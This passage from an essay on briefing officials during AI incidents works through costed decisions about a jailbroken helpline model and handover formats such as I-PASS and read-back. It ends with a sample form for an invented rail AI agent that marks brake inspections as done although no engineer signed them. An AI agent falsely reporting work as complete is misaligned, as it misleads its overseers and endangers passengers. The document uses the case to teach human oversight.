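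The minister can dispute the inputs as well as the result. The 10% is the briefer's estimate, but the people who run the helpline know best how closing it would affect callers. The 400 depends partly on a technical question, how many systems attackers could reach, and partly on a judgement about how bad each break-in would be. If the minister thinks the 400 should be 200, the threshold for choosing withdrawal over leaving the model on rises to 10%, the same as the briefer's estimate, and neither of those two options is better than the other.

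### Waiting for a test

Now suppose a one-day test would settle whether the flaw is serious. The chance that it is serious is still 10%. For simplicity, the only options are leaving the model on or withdrawing it, and the costs and harm are spread evenly over the week.

- Withdrawing for the full week costs 20, whatever the test finds.
- Leaving the model on during the test risks one day's harm, which is 10% of 400/7, or 5.7. There is also a 10% chance that the test finds a serious flaw and the minister withdraws the model for the other six days, which adds 10% of 17.1, or 1.7. The total is about 7.4.
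- Withdrawing only while testing costs 20/7, or 2.9, for the first day, plus the same 1.7 for the other six. The total is about 4.6.

The option with the fewest drawbacks is to switch the model off for a day, run the test, and restore the model if the result is good. This lets the minister act immediately while waiting for evidence.

That ranking leaves out any extra cost of a sudden shutdown. Callers might lose their connection halfway through describing their symptoms, and managers would have to bring in staff to answer the phones. Much of this cost would remain even if the model came back the next morning. Withdrawing the model during the test costs only 2.9 units less than leaving it on, so a fixed cost above about 3 units reverses the order. The exact threshold is 2.9 if a day's warning would avoid the fixed cost, and 3.2 if a later shutdown would be just as disruptive. With a fixed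 cost of 5, for example, withdrawing during the test costs 9.6, and leaving the model on costs between 7.4 and 7.9.

A briefer who knew everything about the jailbreak could therefore still recommend the wrong option if they hadn't called the helpline's managers. That call might also reveal a better option. Restricting the model to vetted users during the test would cost about 3.7 in total, and would probably avoid most of the fixed cost because the helpline would stay open.

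The comparison also depends on the assumption that harm is spread evenly over the week. If attackers already have the jailbreak and would rush to use it, half of the harm might occur on the first day. Leaving the model on during the test would then cost about 21.7, slightly more than withdrawing it for the whole week.

### What the sums leave out

A 10% chance of losing 400 has the same expected cost as a certain loss of 40. A minister may reasonably refuse to treat the two as equal if the harm is permanent. The health service can restart a model, but it can't make stolen patient records secret again. The minister can allow for this by giving permanent harm more weight. Counting it double lowers the threshold for withdrawing the model, rather than leaving it on, from 5% to 2.5%. But a shutdown can also do permanent harm, for instance if a caller with chest pain gives up waiting for an answer.

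The calculations also cover only one decision, but other companies will treat it as a precedent. If the minister withdraws a model over a 10% chance of a serious flaw, developers may expect the same treatment and become slower to report their own flaws. If he leaves it running, he will find it harder to order the next company to take its model offline. A briefer can point out these effects but has no technical basis for estimating their size.

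The official also has a personal reason to withdraw the model, even when another option would do less harm overall. If he withdraws it and prevents an attack, nobody may ever find out, but if he leaves it on and attackers get into a hospital, everyone will know who made the decision. Advisers have a similar reason to exaggerate the danger, particularly if they remember L'Aquila. The briefer shouldn't raise the 10% estimate to protect anyone. If the minister wants to give extra weight to public confidence, he can do so openly, and the written note should record his reasons separately from the briefer's estimate.

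The Treasury's objection, that there are too many unknowns to calculate anything, applies here too. Nobody can measure harm to callers and stolen records in the same unit, and "7.4" looks far more precise than it is. But the minister has to compare these harms anyway, and even rough sums can show which assumption the decision depends on. In this example, it depended on how much harm an abrupt shutdown would do, which few people would have guessed from a report about a jailbreak.

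### Saying in advance what would change the advice

Before a test starts, the briefer should tell the official which result would change the recommendation, when the result will arrive and what the new recommendation would be. Otherwise, people who already favour one option can interpret almost any result as support for it. Jordan's commission similarly recommended that authorities agree in advance on the earthquake probability that would trigger each level of alert. It also advised against introducing new kinds of information during a crisis, so a ministry should agree on its thresholds before one begins.

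Preparing this statement may show that the test isn't worth waiting for. Suppose the test catches only half of serious flaws and never raises a false alarm. A clean result would reduce the chance of a serious flaw from 10% to about 5.3%, which is still above the 5% threshold. If the only options were to leave the model on or withdraw it, the advice would be to withdraw it whatever the test found. A test that caught 80% of serious flaws would be more useful, because a clean result would reduce the chance to about 2.2%, below the threshold.

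For the helpline, with a reliable test, the briefer could say:

> We recommend restricting the model to vetted users tonight, which keeps the helpline open. We think there is about a 10% chance that attackers could use this jailbreak to get into systems like yours. By six tomorrow evening, we'll know from our test whether the model can break into our copy of the booking system. If it can, we'll recommend withdrawing it for the rest of the week; otherwise, we'll recommend reopening it to the public. If we see anyone using the jailbreak on a real system before then, we'll ring you and recommend withdrawing the model at once. You may prefer to withdraw it now if you think no risk to patient records is acceptable, which is a judgment we can't make for you.

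The official and the briefer should also agree on what happens at six if the test is late or unclear. Keeping the restriction for another day has its own downsides, so the official should choose it deliberately instead of letting it continue because nobody called.

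## Fixed briefing formats, read-back and rehearsal

A briefer and an official can agree months before a crisis on what a briefing will contain and in what order. The official then knows where to find each item, and an empty heading is hard to overlook. On June 12, a shared format would have made it obvious that Anthropic's statement announced no repair and that Lutnick's letter, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the problem.

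### Two formats from hospitals

SBAR stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. A nurse using it to brief a doctor by phone says what is happening now, gives the relevant history, says what she thinks is wrong and asks for something specific. In the helpline example, the situation is that people are using a jailbreak, and the background is that the health service depends on the same model. The assessment is how much the jailbreak helps attackers, and the recommendation is to restrict the model to vetted users.

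Doctors use I-PASS when one shift hands its patients to the next. The letters stand for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and contingency plans, and synthesis by receiver. In the last step, the incoming doctor sums up what they have just heard.

Starmer and colleagues (2014) ran the main test of I-PASS in the children's wards of nine American and Canadian teaching hospitals. They counted errors for six months, spent six months introducing the format, then counted again for six months at the same time of year. Across 10,740 admissions, medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and preventable injuries fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Handing over a patient took 2.5 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 before.

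The researchers also measured the rate of injuries that no handover could have prevented, which barely changed (3.0 and 2.8). This makes it less likely that the wards had become safer in general, or that staff had become worse at spotting harm. The doctors who classified the incidents didn't know which period each one came from.

But the study had no comparison group of hospitals without I-PASS, and errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The format was also introduced alongside a two-hour workshop, role-playing, feedback from senior doctors and a publicity campaign, so nobody can tell from this study how much the five headings would have achieved on their own.

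*Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (McCarthy, Motala and colleagues, 2025) looked for evidence on 12 handoff formats. Only SBAR and I-PASS had evidence from more than one study. The reviewers had moderate confidence that I-PASS reduces errors and low confidence in SBAR.

Even "moderate" is a fairly generous rating. *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the fuller version of the review, published by the US government health agency AHRQ, says the reviewers raised the rating from "low" partly because the theory is strong and similar methods work in aviation. Almost all the evidence of benefit to patients came from the people who developed I-PASS. Two randomised trials found no significant effect on patients, although they mostly measured outcomes that a better handover might not change much, such as length of stay.

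An earlier review of SBAR found no benefit in about a third of the studies it covered. Another review found that people learned to follow the format well in classrooms but improved only slightly or moderately on real wards. A German trial covering 1,038 intensive care admissions found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or readmissions when doctors used an extended version of SBAR on a tablet.

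I-PASS has better evidence behind it than SBAR, but it is less like a crisis briefing. Doctors use it every day to hand over responsibility to other doctors who share their vocabulary. SBAR is closer, since a nurse often uses it to phone somebody who has more authority but hasn't seen the patient. A minister may get only one AI briefing of this kind in a career, and no study measured whether either format led to better decisions in government. The improvement in completeness probably does carry over. In the I-PASS study, doctors became more likely to include each of the 14 items the researchers checked for.

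A government version would also need to put the decision first, whereas SBAR leaves the recommendation until last.

### Read-back

In read-back, the listener repeats the message before acting on it. Pilots do this with instructions from air traffic control. Barenfanger, Sautter and colleagues tried it at three American healthcare organisations, where laboratory staff asked whoever took down an urgent result to repeat it (*Improving patient safety by repeating (read-back) telephone reports of critical information*, 2004). The staff caught 29 errors in 822 calls. Each read-back took 12.8 seconds on average, which comes to about six minutes of read-back per error caught.

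Other researchers have tested read-back in simulated hospital emergencies. Anaesthetists were most likely to know a fact if they had repeated it, less likely if they had only acknowledged it, and least likely if they had said nothing. This may be partly because people repeat what they are already paying attention to.

Repeating the exact words catches a misheard number but not a misunderstood term. Suppose a briefer tells a minister that a jailbreak is "narrow, not universal". The minister could repeat that perfectly while believing that only a few people can use it, since "universal" could mean "available to everyone". If he puts it in his own words, he might say, "So hardly anyone can do this, and we needn't warn the hospitals." The briefer can then explain that the jailbreak only gets the model to help with breaking into computers, but anybody with the method can use it, so the hospitals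 do need a warning.

A briefer can check a minister's understanding without seeming to test him by asking, "What will you tell the prime minister?" This is a normal question from an adviser, since the minister will usually have to explain the problem to somebody else, and his answer serves as a read-back. The briefer can also take the blame for any confusion in advance by saying, "I may have explained that badly. What would you say the main risk is?" If the minister has no patience for either question, his private secretary can read the decision back at the end of the call, along with who will carry it out and by when.

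Officials can use read-back too. A minister who says "You're telling me nobody has used this" gives the briefer a chance to reply that they have searched only one day's logs.

### How NASA rates a simulation

A format can also show how far to trust a result. NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), first issued in full in 2008, grew out of the loss of Columbia, when engineers had relied on a computer model far outside the conditions it had been tested in. *Dimensions of Credibility in Models and Simulations*, by Steele, a simulation analyst at NASA, explains that a main purpose of the standard was to stop people from presenting a result on its own.

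For a critical decision, meaning one that affects human safety or mission success, Steele says managers must hear the best estimate along with its uncertainty, its credibility score, and any warnings that came up while the simulation was running. They must also hear if the engineers are using the simulation outside the range in which they have checked it.

The 2008 standard had eight credibility factors. The current one has 11, divided into those about the simulation itself and those about a particular result from it.

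| Group | Factor | Roughly what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Data pedigree | Quality of the data used to build it |
| Simulation | Verification | Whether it does the calculations its designers intended |
| Simulation | Validation | How well it matches the real world |
| Simulation | Technical review | Who else has examined it |
| Simulation | Process management | How carefully the team controlled its development |
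| Result | Use assessment | Whether this use is within its tested range |
| Result | Input pedigree | Quality of the data fed in this time |
| Result | Uncertainty | How well the team knows the margin of error |
| Result | Robustness | How much the answer changes if the inputs change |
| Result | Technical review | Who else has examined this analysis |
| Result | Process management | How carefully the team controlled this analysis |

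Each factor gets a score from 0 to 4, and engineers can plot the scores on a bar or radar chart. ESRD's *Trustworthiness in Simulation* objects that such charts rate how mature a process is, not how wrong the prediction could be. ESRD sells simulation software, but the objection is fair, because a careful team can score well on most factors and still produce a prediction too uncertain to act on.

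Steele also says that the worst combination is a narrow margin of error that nobody has much confidence in, because a wide margin at least leaves decision makers some flexibility. A briefer gives a minister this combination by reporting that a safeguard blocks "99.2%" of attacks on the basis of one afternoon's testing.

During the approval process, some people at NASA complained that the credibility scale was too complex and too subjective. Steele replied that simulations are complex and that decision making is subjective anyway. He reports no test of whether managers make better decisions with the scores. NASA slides from April described the standard as not mandatory and let each programme decide whether to use it (NASA, 2010). The 2024 version is "highly recommended" for critical decisions but still binds only the programmes that adopt it.

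Eleven scores are too many to report in a phone call. For an AI failure, the most useful factor is probably the use assessment, because customers often use a model in a different setting from the one where its developers tested it. A ministry could give that assessment in one line, such as "The company tested this safeguard on chat, but we use it on an agent that can change patient records."

### Documents written for AI models

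Developers publish a system card, sometimes called a model card, with most major models. It describes what the model can do, how the developer tested it and which safeguards it has. System cards are the obvious place to look when a model fails, but they are long, and McCaslin and colleagues found that they often leave out basic facts about the tests. For example, a card may say that a model scored above the human average without explaining who those humans were.

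Their reporting standard, STREAM, is a checklist for these documents, drawn up with the help of 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. It comes with a three-page template. Three of its items would be particularly useful to an official:

- which test results would show that a model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability
- how long staff had to study the results before the model's release
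- whether anyone disagreed about what the results meant.

If publishing a detail would help attackers, McCaslin and colleagues suggest giving it to an independent body and printing that body's statement instead. STREAM so far covers only one kind of chemical and biological test. It measures how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test was, so an official should not take a high score to mean that a model is safe.

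In *Impact Assessment Card*, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) designed and tested a much shorter format, a one-page card that gives a system's purpose, benefits, risks, remedies and technical details, with a link to the full report. The 235 participants were 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the American public. Each wrote two emails recommending or opposing the use of an AI system in a supermarket, one after reading a card and the other after reading a full report on a different system.

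| Group | Email score out of 5, report | Email score, card | Average time, report | Average time, card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2.17 | 3.53 | 7 min 40 s | 6 min 5 s |
| Compliance experts | 2.31 | 3.59 | 9 min 55 s | 7 min 24 s |
| Public | 1.91 | 2.92 | 6 min 34 s | 5 min 26 s |

People wrote better emails in less time with the card, and compliance experts, the group most like a regulator's staff, saved the most time. But two of the researchers scored the emails themselves, and although they didn't know which document each writer had used, they gave credit for covering risks and remedies, which have their own section on the card. The scores therefore show that people found and used the card's contents, not that they reached the right decision. The study also didn't test people during a crisis.

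Some participants thought the card was too simple, and one developer suspected that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Bogucka and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people found a short AI model card easier to understand than a long one but trusted the AI slightly less. Providing the full report along with the one-page card is a reasonable answer to both problems, provided somebody on the official's staff has time to read the report.

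A shorter document isn't automatically clearer. Schwartz and Waters warn that technical results without context can leave decision makers less sure what to do.

A ministry that relies on a model can prepare much of a one-page briefing before anything goes wrong. It can record which version it uses, what the model is connected to, what the developer has tested, who can switch the model off and what staff would do without it. Collecting these facts during an emergency takes hours. They change slowly, but somebody has to update them whenever the developer releases a new version.

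### Crisis exercises

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, ran the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 specialists from government and industry spent about four hours talking through a response. After a second exercise that September, the agency published a playbook in January 2025 with a checklist of what companies should volunteer about an incident, including how they detected it and which systems it affected. The checklist suggests that the government could not count on companies to provide these facts without being asked.

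RAND, an American research organisation, has run exercises in which players act as senior US security officials. In its "Robot Insurgency" scenario, the players faced attacks on important systems without knowing whether people or an AI acting by itself was responsible. They wanted to know this more than almost anything because their response depended on it, but the briefers in the game could not tell them. Hugging Face's defenders faced much the same problem during the July 2026 break-in, when they at first couldn't identify the attacker they were fighting.

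Exercises like these reveal which information and phone numbers are missing. They are poor evidence of how a minister would decide, because the players know that nobody will get hurt. Neither exercise compared one way of briefing with another.

A ministry can run a smaller rehearsal in half an hour. The briefer fills in the agreed form for an invented incident and phones an aide. The aide then briefs the minister or a stand-in, who says what they would do and why. Comparing that answer with the form shows which facts got lost. The rehearsal also gives the official some of the practice that the students in Payne and colleagues' experiment needed before they could choose well under a time limit.

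### A one-page form

The form below combines the decision, the evidence and the options for an invented incident. A rail operator uses an AI agent to plan repairs, and the transport minister has to decide what to do about it. The operator could have filled in the first four rows months earlier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | AI agent, version 3.2, that plans train repairs at 40 depots. It can open jobs and mark them as done. |
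| Who can stop it | The operator's duty engineer. Removing its power to close jobs takes 20 minutes, and switching it off takes an hour. |
| If it is off | Staff plan repairs on paper, and about a third of morning trains don't run. |
| Earlier tests | The developer tested how well it plans. Nobody tested whether it closes jobs that staff haven't done. |
| Decision needed | Whether to restrict the agent or switch it off, by 10pm, when the night shift starts. |
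| What we observed | Since Monday, at the three depots we have checked, the agent has marked 14 of 260 brake inspections as done without an engineer's signature. Engineers have now inspected nine of those 14 trains, and one had worn brakes. The other five are out of service. |
| What we infer | There is about a 90% chance that other depots have the same problem, because all 40 use the same version and all three we checked were affected. |
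| What we don't know | Why the agent does this, and how many trains at the other 37 depots have missed an inspection. |
| Is it still happening? | We have stopped it at three depots. It is probably continuing at the rest. |
| How bad could it get? | A train could fail to stop in time, if it had a brake fault and the driver's own test also missed it. No agreed severity scale covers this kind of failure. |
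| Options | (1) Leave it on and have staff check every closed job. We have enough staff tonight for half the depots. (2) Remove its power to close jobs. About one morning train in 20 will run late. (3) Switch it off. About a third of morning trains won't run. |
| Recommendation | Option 2, at every depot. Also hold any train without a signed brake inspection. This will cancel some services, and we will know how many by midnight. |
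| What would change it | If the agent closes any job after we remove its power to do so, we will ring you and recommend switching it off. |
| Who says so | The operator's engineers, who chose this system. The developer has not confirmed the fault, and nobody outside the company has checked our findings. |
| Next update | 6am, even if there is nothing new. |
| Read-back, in the minister's words | "It can't sign off repairs from tonight, and no train leaves without a brake check that a person has signed." |
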